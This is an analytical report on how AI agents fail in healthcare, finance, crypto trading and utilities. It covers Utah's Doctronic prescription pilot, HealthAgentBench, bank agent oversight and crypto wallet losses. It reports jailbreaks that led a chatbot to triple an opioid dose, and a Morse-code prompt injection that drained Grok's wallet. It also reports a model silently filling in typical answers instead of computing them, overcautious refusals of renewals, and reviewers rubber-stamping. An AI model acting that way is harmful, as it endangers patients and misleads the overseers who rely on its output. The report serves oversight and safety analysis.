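The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms and, despite its title, carries signatures from October 2025. The state allows the AI to authorise prescription renewals and won't pursue it for practising without a licence. It also won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI authorised. Privacy law still applies, and patients keep their right to sue. The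 agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, and Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still operating in December 2026.

State and federal rules don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

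A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed medicines.
3. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and new illnesses.
4. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy, or passes the case to a Doctronic physician.

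The AI can't start a new medicine or change a treatment plan. Its list of about 190 drugs includes antidepressants, contraceptives, asthma inhalers and blood thinners, but no controlled substances or injections.

Human review decreases in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month.

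Later accounts differ on the details. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describe a first stage of 250 renewals for each group of medicines. The agreement's drug list has at least nine groups, so this would mean about 2,250 advance checks instead of 250. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check only a 10% sample in the second stage, which would be much weaker than the agreement requires.

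In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after the fact (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason in the first stage, but it doesn't apply to the later stages, when a patient may have taken the medicine before anyone reviews the renewal.

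### What the agent cannot see

Doctronic's AI uses pharmacy dispensing records and what the patient tells it, but it doesn't necessarily have access to the patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information the AI could miss, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy, and a hospital discharge note that stopped the drug. A prescription can also look active in the dispensing data after a specialist has cancelled it.

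The office concedes that this information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot treats. But it argues that ordinary renewals often rely on no better information. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from dispensing history alone. Requiring a full record would also exclude many patients, since about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or book a free video visit.

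The comparison with ordinary care is fair, although a rushed doctor can often open the record when something looks odd. The office is less convincing when it argues that full records would bring only a modest benefit because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. In the same memo, it proposes a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone and current laboratory results for those on three blood-thinning drugs, all of which were on the list. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that had passed the earlier expert review.

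Integrating agents with legacy systems is part of the problem here. By 2021, about 96% of US acute care hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had used certified electronic records, according to the memo, but the systems still exchange information poorly. An agent gets no error message when a record lacks a diagnosis, as with the silent faults in OccuBench.

### What the pilot's reviewers found

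Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest, which went to a second physician. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. When the AI declined to renew and passed the case on, physicians agreed with it 69% of the time and called it overly cautious 31% of the time.

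As shares of all requests, these figures come to:

- first physician questioned a recommended renewal: 0.72 × 9% ≈ 6.5%
- neither physician found it appropriate: 0.72 × 3% ≈ 2.2%
- AI declined and a physician thought it too cautious: 0.28 × 31% ≈ 8.7%

The 97% figure is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. Still, the disagreements don't look like pure chance. If each physician objected to a random 9% of renewals, both would object to the same one only 0.8% of the time, but both objected to 3%, so some of those renewals probably did have a problem. The problems may have been small, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that in the first three months, Doctronic rated its disagreements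 between no risk and "minor-to-moderate risk".

Doctronic employed the reviewers and supplied the ratings. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports Michelle Mello's criticism that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one, according to Fierce Healthcare.

A second Utah pilot, Legion, has a stricter test. Its AI renews psychiatric medicines and needs an agreement rate above 98% on its first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's agreement lists similar measures but sets no minimum. Legion's 98% rule allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An agent with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass this first stage about one time in eight, so Doctronic would probably fail Legion's test even on its more favourable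 figure, provided both companies count agreement the same way.

In the newest figures, which cover January to September, Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. This is hard to reconcile with a 72% recommendation rate unless the two figures have different denominators. For example, the 72% may cover only patients who finished the questions.

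### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Physicians in the pilot questioned some of the AI's decisions, but nobody knows what share of its errors they caught because the total number of errors is unknown. To measure that share, researchers would have to insert known mistakes among the renewals and count how many the physicians found, or check the approved cases against full medical records.

The agreement rate is a doubtful measure of safety because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney disease, the AI and the physician would both miss it and agree with each other. Human review lowers *u* in the model of serious harm only if the reviewer can see something the agent missed.

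Utah's draft law recognises some of these weaknesses. It defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific person before it reaches the patient, with authority to reject it. According to Nonalgorithmic, five arrangements would not count:

- reviewing some outputs but not others
- reviewing an output only once the patient has received it
- verifying that the software worked or the paperwork was filled in, without judging the output itself
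- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- overloading the clinician, or leaving them without the time or facts to judge each output

By this standard, the second and third stages of the Doctronic pilot don't include meaningful review. Late checks can still reveal a pattern of errors, but slowly, and patients may already have the pills by then. If an agent makes two dangerous renewals in a month and physicians check a random 5% of its work, the chance that they see at least one of the two is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%.

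The last item on Utah's list is the hardest to enforce. It resembles the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues described. A hospital can meet every formal requirement for approval even if its clinicians have only a few seconds to review each case.

Liability also affects how carefully clinicians review. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment by Brown University researchers in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Without AI in the case, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist still missed it, but fell to 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. The greater legal risk of missing something the AI flagged gives clinicians a reason to defer to the software even when they doubt it.

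In a second study, about 75% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. An independent first reading might therefore protect the doctor in court as well as the patient. But these experiments measured mock jurors' opinions about a diagnostic tool and did not test whether radiologists found more errors.

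Utah's draft would give clinicians a further incentive to accept the AI's output. A clinician who acts on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care unless something in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The hospital and the developer would get no such protection. For systems that act before review, whoever controls the system could face a malpractice claim as if they were a health care provider. This would make companies pay for errors that no reviewer stopped. Doctronic's terms of service, by contrast, included a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice," which the policy memo quotes and proposes deleting.

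### HealthAgentBench

If clinicians can't catch every error, the agents' own error rate matters more. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 75 tasks based on real patient records and images. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI tools to hospitals. The agents worked without internet access and had one scored attempt at each task.

Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 57.3% of tasks, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 50.7% each. The lowest score was 32.0%, for Claude Opus 5. With 75 tasks, the margin of error on the top score is about 11 points, so the order of the best three could change in another test. Results varied far more by type of task:

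| Type of task | Tasks | Best result | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building models to predict medical events or cancer survival | 11 | 11 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Answering questions from patient records | 6 | 6 | Opus 5.5 |
| Marking tumour areas on tissue slides | 10 | 9 | Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| Finding errors in patient records | 8 | 4 | Opus 5.5 |
| Identifying abnormalities on CT scans | 10 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol |
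| Answering questions about MRI scans | 10 | 2 | GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 |

The other two types were correcting X-ray reports and choosing tumour slides.

To pass a CT task, an agent had to classify every listed abnormality correctly. If a scan needed ten independent judgements and an agent got each one right 90% of the time, it would pass only about 35% of scans (0.9¹⁰). That standard is sensible for an agent working alone, since one missed tumour can matter more than nine correct findings, but it is stricter than necessary for an assistant to a radiologist who reads the scan anyway. To succeed at prediction, agents had to match or beat existing statistical methods. Those methods may themselves predict poorly, so success does not necessarily mean that an agent's predictions were accurate.

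Finding errors in records most closely resembles the Utah pilot's problem of incomplete data. Liu and colleagues inserted mistakes such as impossible measurements and conflicting patient details into a hospital database with more than 800,000 rows. The best agent found everything required in only half of the tasks. A health agent that relies on records without checking them will sometimes act on the mistakes they contain.

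When Opus 5 had to answer 51 questions about patient records in a single task, it skipped 24 of the calculations and filled in the most common answers from its examples. It got 27 right, compared with 48 when the same questions came in smaller groups. A clinician skimming the results would find these errors hard to notice because typical values look plausible. The newer Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly whether they came together or in smaller groups.

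The benchmark covers analysis but omits most of the work that hospitals now delegate, such as appointment booking, insurance requests and prescription renewals. It also includes no other sectors for comparison. In SQBench and OccuBench, which do compare sectors, healthcare was neither the hardest nor the easiest.

### Security tests of the chatbot

Mindgard, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin, mislabelling methamphetamine and spreading false claims about vaccines, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). The testers described the chatbot as one of the easiest systems they had broken.

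The pilot uses a different version of the chatbot from the public one and excludes opioids. The Utah office also reported hard stops against dispensing controlled substances and concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit harm to typical users. A security test, however, must consider people who lie to obtain a drug or steal a patient's account. The identity check and the restricted drug list protect against them better than the model's judgement does, because both still work after someone has fooled the model.

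Mindgard's result is therefore evidence about a chatbot that produces text. If testers got the pilot version to send an unsafe renewal to a pharmacy, that would be evidence about an agent.

### Why data leaks are more visible than clinical errors

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, affects how much information agents can access and which of their failures become public. For most purposes other than treatment, it limits access to the minimum necessary information. This should make a leak less damaging (a lower *s*), but an agent with less information may make more mistakes (a higher *p*).

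Under HIPAA, seeing or using health data without permission is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data were compromised. The organisation must tell affected patients within 60 days of discovering the breach. If 500 or more people are affected, the organisation must also notify the federal government by the same deadline, and the government publishes the case. Organisations report smaller breaches to the government annually.

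These duties give hospitals a reason to investigate suspected leaks that other companies might ignore. Gravitee's survey counted suspected incidents, so the presumption of a breach may have raised healthcare's figure beyond the general detection effect. The British managers surveyed work under different privacy law, but two thirds of the respondents were American.

HIPAA's breach rule doesn't cover clinical errors, which can take much longer to appear. PocketOS's customers noticed their missing bookings the next morning. A patient who continues a drug that is slowly damaging their kidneys may feel well for months, then go to a hospital whose staff have never heard of Doctronic. The pilot agreement requires the company to report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", and it exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.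 Doctronic must log the AI's decisions, but a doctor who treats the patient later may not know to ask for the log.

Utah's draft law would help by requiring hospitals to record, for each AI tool, which version is running, who must review its output and who is told when it fails. An investigator could then connect an injury to the software that contributed to it.

### The claim that health agents fail most

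The survey evidence doesn't support the claim that AI agents fail most often in healthcare. Healthcare came first in Gravitee's count of incidents, but its lead over other sectors may be due to chance. Professional services had a higher rollback rate than healthcare in Sinch's survey. Neither survey included a question about whether an agent had harmed a patient.

Clinical harm has to be assessed separately, using evidence from agents that took clinical actions. The missed brain bleed in the jury experiments involved a diagnostic tool, and Mindgard's findings involved a chatbot. The Utah pilot offers the most direct figures on an agent that takes such actions. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic has since said publicly that there were no adverse events.

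Those results are only partly reassuring. Even if Doctronic had followed 600 AI-completed renewals perfectly and found no harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1 in 200 at the usual 95% confidence level. Physicians also reviewed the renewals in advance until at least July, so most of the results come from an agent working under a doctor's review. Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon afterwards, and only results from that stage can show how often the agent causes harm on its own.

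## Banks and cryptocurrency trading: similar work under different rules

Banks and cryptocurrency traders both let software move money, but under different rules. Supervisors inspect banks, and a bank can often stop or reverse a payment. People who run crypto trading agents face much lighter supervision, and a crypto transfer is usually final once the network records it. The two therefore offer a rough natural comparison, in which no researcher assigned anyone to either set of rules. The surveys don't help with this comparison, because finance's 69% rollback rate and 88.7% incident rate don't measure lost money.

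### Agents inside banks

The best-known bank agents mostly prepare work for people. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. At DBS, a Singaporean bank, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. At the US bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on an in-house platform called Eliza, and JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo run similar platforms. Each week, Stripe, a payments company, accepts more than 1,300 code changes that agents wrote and people reviewed. These numbers show how widely the firms use agents but not how often the agents fail.

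Shared platforms carry a risk like the one at Drift. If a platform gives new agents overly broad credentials by default, every agent built on it has the same weakness.

The lead author, Mike Hsu, once ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. The paper, a working draft, proposes an "Agent Reliability Profile", a document in which a bank states how independently one deployed agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls apply to it. A bank can compile a profile from its own records, test the agent itself, or pay an independent assessor to test it.

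The profile sorts agents into five tiers of autonomy:

| Tier | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Read and suggest, but take no action | A research tool drafts a summary of an earnings call, and an analyst publishes it |
| T1 | Help with single actions when a person asks | A tool drafts an email about a fee change, and a manager edits and sends it |
| T2 | Carry out several steps, with a person approving every material action | A loan agent checks credit and income and fills in the application, but pauses before each change to a system |
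| T3 | Handle a whole task and ask for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | A trade-surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts and passes on any that involve a restricted security |
| T4 | Act without approval, within limits that software enforces | A card-fraud system approves or declines payments within milliseconds |

An agent with no clear limits gets no tier. The paper labels it "unprofiled" and treats this as a problem for the bank to fix.

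A bank's agent with an approval step still counts as T3 rather than T2 if the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex. Hsu and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by occasionally planting a wrong proposal and blocking it from taking effect if they approve it. Unlike the agreement rates in the Utah prescription pilot, this would measure part of *u*, the chance that nobody stops a bad action in time. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, about 40% of similar errors would get past them, give or take 14 percentage points.

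Hsu and colleagues also argue that a well-designed T4 agent can be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup has stopped paying attention. That is plausible where software can recognise a dangerous action, such as a payment above a set amount. It is less convincing where the danger depends on context, such as when a loan officer must judge whether an applicant's story is believable.

### Why card payments don't wait for approval

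A bank has to approve or decline a card payment while the customer waits at the till. If a bank handled 10 million payments a day, reviewing each one for ten seconds would take almost 3,500 people working eight hours a day. Each mistake also does limited harm. A customer whose payment the system wrongly declines can try another card, and a fraudulent payment can't exceed the card's remaining limit.

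A loan application takes much longer than a cryptocurrency trade, so a pause before each change adds little delay. Errors also become harder to undo as they spread. A wrong income figure may affect the decision to lend, then the contract, then years of repayments. At T2, the reviewer sees which record the agent is about to change.

Hsu and colleagues rank actions by how hard they are to undo. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, blocking a card is partially reversible, and releasing a wire transfer is irreversible. By this ranking, some bank payments are as final as crypto transfers, so reversibility explains less of the contrast than it seems to. Banks can reduce the risk by not letting agents release the money. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that investigates payment problems can read files, draft messages and update internal notes, but software blocks any attempt to move funds.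 This keeps *A*, the number of consequential actions, close to zero for the most dangerous kind.

The card-fraud system in the table may not use a language model. Banks used statistical models to detect fraud long before language models existed, and US guidance treats the two kinds of system differently.

### SR 26-2 and the rules that still apply

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from relying on a model. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) advises banks to test models before use, have independent experts challenge them, compare their predictions with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring them. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers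 conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI.

As a result, the guidance covers a statistical model that flags fraudulent payments but not a language-model agent that does the same job, even though banks understand the agent less well.

The exclusion has a limited effect because SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. Under the footnote, banks should also apply their general risk management to anything the guidance leaves out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents are still subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general.

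Hsu and colleagues nevertheless see a vacuum, and both views can be true. A supervisor can act against a bank if reckless management lets its agent cause losses, but the bank and its examiner have no agreed standard for judging the agent beforehand.

Banks must also report a serious breach to regulators within 36 hours, whether or not it involves AI, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026). PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine inspections by June. By October, three US regulators were asking banks about Chinese-developed technology, agents in cyber defence, and whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes,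 2026).

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a new guide to the questions and documents that examiners may use at state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal exclusion, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

More specific federal guidance has been slow to arrive. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the OCC would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request up to 2 December, although it lists a November bulletin titled "Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework" and proposed guidance on outside suppliers. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026)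 reports that the OCC expects that banks may extend agents to "material financial decisions". Banks could therefore give agents more important work before anyone settles how to examine them.

### Singapore's checks before each action

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, took a more detailed approach. In July 2026, it published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with industry partners. Under SAFR, as Hsu and colleagues describe it, a control system checks each action before the agent can carry it out. The system checks which agent is acting and on whose authority, whether the institution's controls allow the action, and whether it exceeds a risk threshold. It then records the result in a log designed to reveal tampering.

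SR 26-2 has no equivalent for agents and lets each bank choose its own controls. But SAFR is a reference model, so the two countries may differ more in how much detail they provide than in what they require of banks. SAFR is also too new to show whether agents in Singapore lose less money.

A threshold must be set sensibly, but it can work even when the agent doesn't know it has made a mistake. The crypto incidents below show why that matters.

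### Three agents that lost cryptocurrency

**Lobstar Wilde** gave away its tokens by mistake in February 2026. Its owner was Nik Pash, whom the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) identifies as an OpenAI employee. Writing as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash describes giving the agent a crypto wallet holding $50,000, a Twitter account and the ability to trade, and telling it to do whatever it wanted. The mistake happened in several steps:

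1. A stranger created a token in the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens.
2. The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.
3. Its session crashed because the name of a tool exceeded a 200-character limit. The software normally saves important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step.
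4. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. It relearned the habit of giving tokens away but not that it already owned 52 million of them.
5. Someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of tokens, checked its balance only afterwards, took the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it.

Pash values the gift at about $450,000, and the OECD values it at $441,000. Chloe (2026), writing for the crypto site ChainCatcher, also gives another explanation, that the agent misplaced a decimal point and sent a thousand times too much. Pash's version fits better, because a thousandth of the gift would have been worth about $440, well above the $320 request, and the mistaken amount would have had to match the agent's entire balance by coincidence.

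The headline value overstates the loss. According to SolanaFloor's *AI Agent Accidentally Gifts Entire $441K Memecoin Holdings*, the recipient reportedly sold the tokens for about $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for such a large sale. The tokens had cost Pash almost nothing, and publicity about the mistake brought in trading fees. Pash says the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day. The incident counts as a task failure, since Pash had set no limit for the agent to exceed.

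AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, lost money to an attacker on 18 March 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the attacker reportedly got into the agent's control dashboard and queued two prompts that led it to send 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that AIXBT's team then paused the dashboard and moved its keys.

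Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports two conflicting explanations. The agent's account posted that it "got baited" into the transfer and put the loss at only 30 ether. A project representative denied that anyone had tricked the agent and blamed unauthorised access to its systems. An outsider compromised the agent in either version, but the remedy differs. A model that resists manipulation better might not have helped if the orders came through the agent's own dashboard. The agent got the size of the loss wrong, which is a reason to distrust the rest of its explanation, but the project also had an interest in defending its product.

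In May 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok lost tokens from a wallet that xAI had not set up. Bankr, a crypto service, had created the wallet automatically, and Grok's X account controlled it. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, an attacker sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools, then used a coded reply to get the transfer authorised. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) says the attacker used Morse code and obtained 3 billion tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000.

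Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. Bankr has since recovered about 80% of the funds, and the rest is in dispute. An irreversible transfer doesn't always mean a total loss, but the victim may have to rely on whoever holds the money to return it.

Lobstar Wilde and Grok's wallet acted without approval but seem to have lacked the enforced limits required for T4 on Hsu and colleagues' scale. A cap of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped both losses. The same cap might only have slowed the attack on AIXBT, because someone who controls a dashboard may be able to raise the cap or send many small payments. Caps are also harder to set for a new token, because its price can change several-fold in a day.

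### Other differences between banks and crypto traders

Three crypto losses don't show that crypto agents fail more often than bank agents, because nobody has counted how many transfers crypto agents make.

The agents also do different work. The crypto agents could send money, whereas the agents at DBS and Stripe draft assessments and write code. Without the ability to make payments, an agent can't send money to the wrong person, whatever the law requires. Regulation may be one reason banks restrict their agents this way, but a bank also has its own money and reputation to protect.

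The people who run the agents differ too. A bank employs staff to control risk, while Pash was experimenting, partly for fun, with an outdated version of the agent software. Strict rules might have made Pash more careful, but working for an employer might have done so too.

Attackers could easily reach the crypto agents. Anyone on X could post a message to Grok, and a thief can spend stolen tokens almost at once. An internal bank agent may never read a stranger's message, but banks do face capable attackers. Anand and colleagues report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, someone in China probably used their own AI agents to hack South Korean banks.

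Differences in disclosure may distort the comparison most. Blockchains record transfers publicly, and Lobstar Wilde attracted attention by joking about its mistake. A bank has to tell its regulators about a serious breach, but it can often keep smaller losses private. In September 2026, Hsu and colleagues described a serious harm event involving an agent at a regulated institution as a future possibility. This suggests that they knew of none that had already happened, but it is weak evidence about smaller losses.

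A better test would follow the same firms before and after a change in the rules. The OCC's October 2026 final rule on stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady price, may eventually allow something close to this because it brings some crypto companies under a bank supervisor. But it applies to companies that issue the tokens, so the people who run trading agents could remain outside it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

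On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a regulated US broker, lost more than 600 times as much as these three agents combined, without using any AI agents. Knight sent customers' share orders to the market through an automated router. The SEC (2013), which regulates US securities markets, traced the loss to two mistakes made seven years apart. In 2005, Knight moved some code and broke a function it no longer intended to use, but left the function in the router. In late July 2012, it installed new code incorrectly, and certain customer orders then triggered the broken function.

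The router could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. The SEC puts Knight's loss at more than $460 million, above the commonly quoted $440 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. An automatic check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones could have stopped the router within seconds, since it was sending about 1,500 orders a second on average.

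Regulation had not prevented this, although the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to limit the risks of their access to markets. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The fine was less than 3% of the loss, so the loss was a much stronger reason to install better controls. Knight's shares fell by three quarters in two days, according to the Associated Press's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and the firm needed $400 million from outside to survive. It later merged with Getco, one of the firms that had rescued it.

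In November 2014, the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, a broader set of rules for trading technology. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Makes Cybersecurity Mandatory for Securities Exchanges* (2014) cites Knight as one of the failures that prompted it. The regulation requires "certain key market participants" (SEC, 2014) to reduce system failures and recover from them better. These firms must report system changes every quarter and have an objective reviewer check their compliance every year.

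SIFMA's *SEC Open Meeting on Regulation SCI* records other safeguards that SEC chair Mary Jo White listed at the time: market-wide trading halts, limits on price movements, controls at brokers, and kill switches at exchanges. Not all of them were responses to Knight, since the market access rule was already in force.

Regulation SCI also had a significant gap, because the 2013 proposal covered only brokers that ran large enough trading venues of their own, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. When the SEC adopted the final version, White said that whether to extend it to other firms was still an important question. A broker outside the rules could therefore still have a router like Knight's, although an exchange's kill switch could cut off its orders. Lobstar Wilde sent its tokens directly to another wallet, so no exchange could have stopped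 the transfer.

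## Utilities and public agencies: agents on old systems

Utilities and public agencies depend on a lot of old technology, including systems that open valves, switch power lines or calculate benefits. Old systems can contain leftover code, as Knight Capital's router did with a function the firm had stopped using years earlier. An agent's mistake in these systems could disrupt an essential service, but few such failures are publicly known. The surveys don't fill this gap, because the six industries Sinch covered don't include utilities or government.

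### Why old systems cause trouble

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic signals. Utilities build their plants to last for decades, and the control equipment often stays in place for much of that time.

In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries report that many operational technology (OT) sites rely on older equipment without standard data formats, and that suppliers' private protocols make it hard to combine readings from different machines. The agencies don't estimate how much of the equipment is old. In its *State of Digital Government Review* (2025), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 28%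 of central government systems were legacy technology in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier.

An old records system may offer no way for other software to request a single record. The deployer can give the agent a bulk copy of the data, which soon goes out of date, or let it use a clerk's screens and login. With that login, the agent can do everything the clerk can. If it changes the wrong address, the log may show only that the clerk's account made the change. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's actions under an identity distinct from any person's or machine's, but an old system may not support one.

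Testing is also harder, because a programmer can try a change on a copy of the software, but few utilities have a second treatment plant to test on. The agencies recommend starting on test equipment, moving to realistic systems outside production, and only then trying the AI on the live plant. Even so, some mistakes will appear only in live use, and restoring a controller's settings from a backup doesn't bring back water it has already released. A release like this leads to a high *u* more directly than anything in the software cases, where the lost data was eventually recovered.

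Old systems may soon need more changes than their owners can test. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI tools uncover hidden flaws in quick succession. An operator without a test system would have to install each update untested or leave a known flaw open.

### Paperwork, advice and control

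CISA and its partners sort AI uses by how close they are to the machinery. This is a shortened version of their list:

| Part of the organisation | Examples | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices and local controllers | Sensors, motors, programmable controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| Supervision of a process or site | Control-room screens, stores of past readings | Predictive models that warn of faults or recommend actions |
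| Business networks | Planning and office software | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of exported plant data |

The list includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show what utilities have deployed. But the agencies say that language models are typically used on the business side, while predictive models are used closer to the equipment. A utility's agent is therefore more likely to rearrange work orders than to open valves.

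Official descriptions from 2026 are vaguer. Cyber agencies from five countries write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and "support mission-critical capabilities". That phrase could cover anything from summarising maintenance logs to operating a substation. The guide's examples are hypothetical and mostly administrative, such as approving purchases, sorting support requests and installing software updates.

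An AI system's advice can still affect equipment when people follow it. In a fictional case from the December guide, a utility uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, hoping to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The agencies list replacing equipment too early as the risk, but a failure the AI doesn't predict could do more damage.

False alarms also make staff more likely to miss real warnings, because they learn to ignore the system. Suppose a company has 1,000 generators, of which ten will fail in the next month. A model that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy generators would produce nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones. Roughly 85% of its warnings would be wrong, even though the model sounds accurate. The agencies therefore advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

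A utility may also acquire AI it didn't plan for. Some suppliers already build AI into OT devices, a few of which may need an internet connection to work, and the agencies expect future devices to use AI to modify controls. They suggest that operators negotiate contracts under which suppliers disclose AI features and let operators turn them off. Without such terms, an ordinary equipment upgrade could let AI control machinery where it previously only gave advice.

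### What people should keep under their control

CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their other recommendations include:

- limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved
- sending data out of the plant network to the AI, so that the AI needs no standing access to the plant
- setting limits at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation
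- keeping staff able to run the equipment without AI

The agencies worry that when AI directly influences controls, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If a person had to approve every adjustment, an agent that adjusted a pump every two seconds would need 1,800 approvals an hour. For fast processes, the agencies therefore suggest setting safety thresholds at which a person steps in. Conventional automation can still handle routine adjustments.

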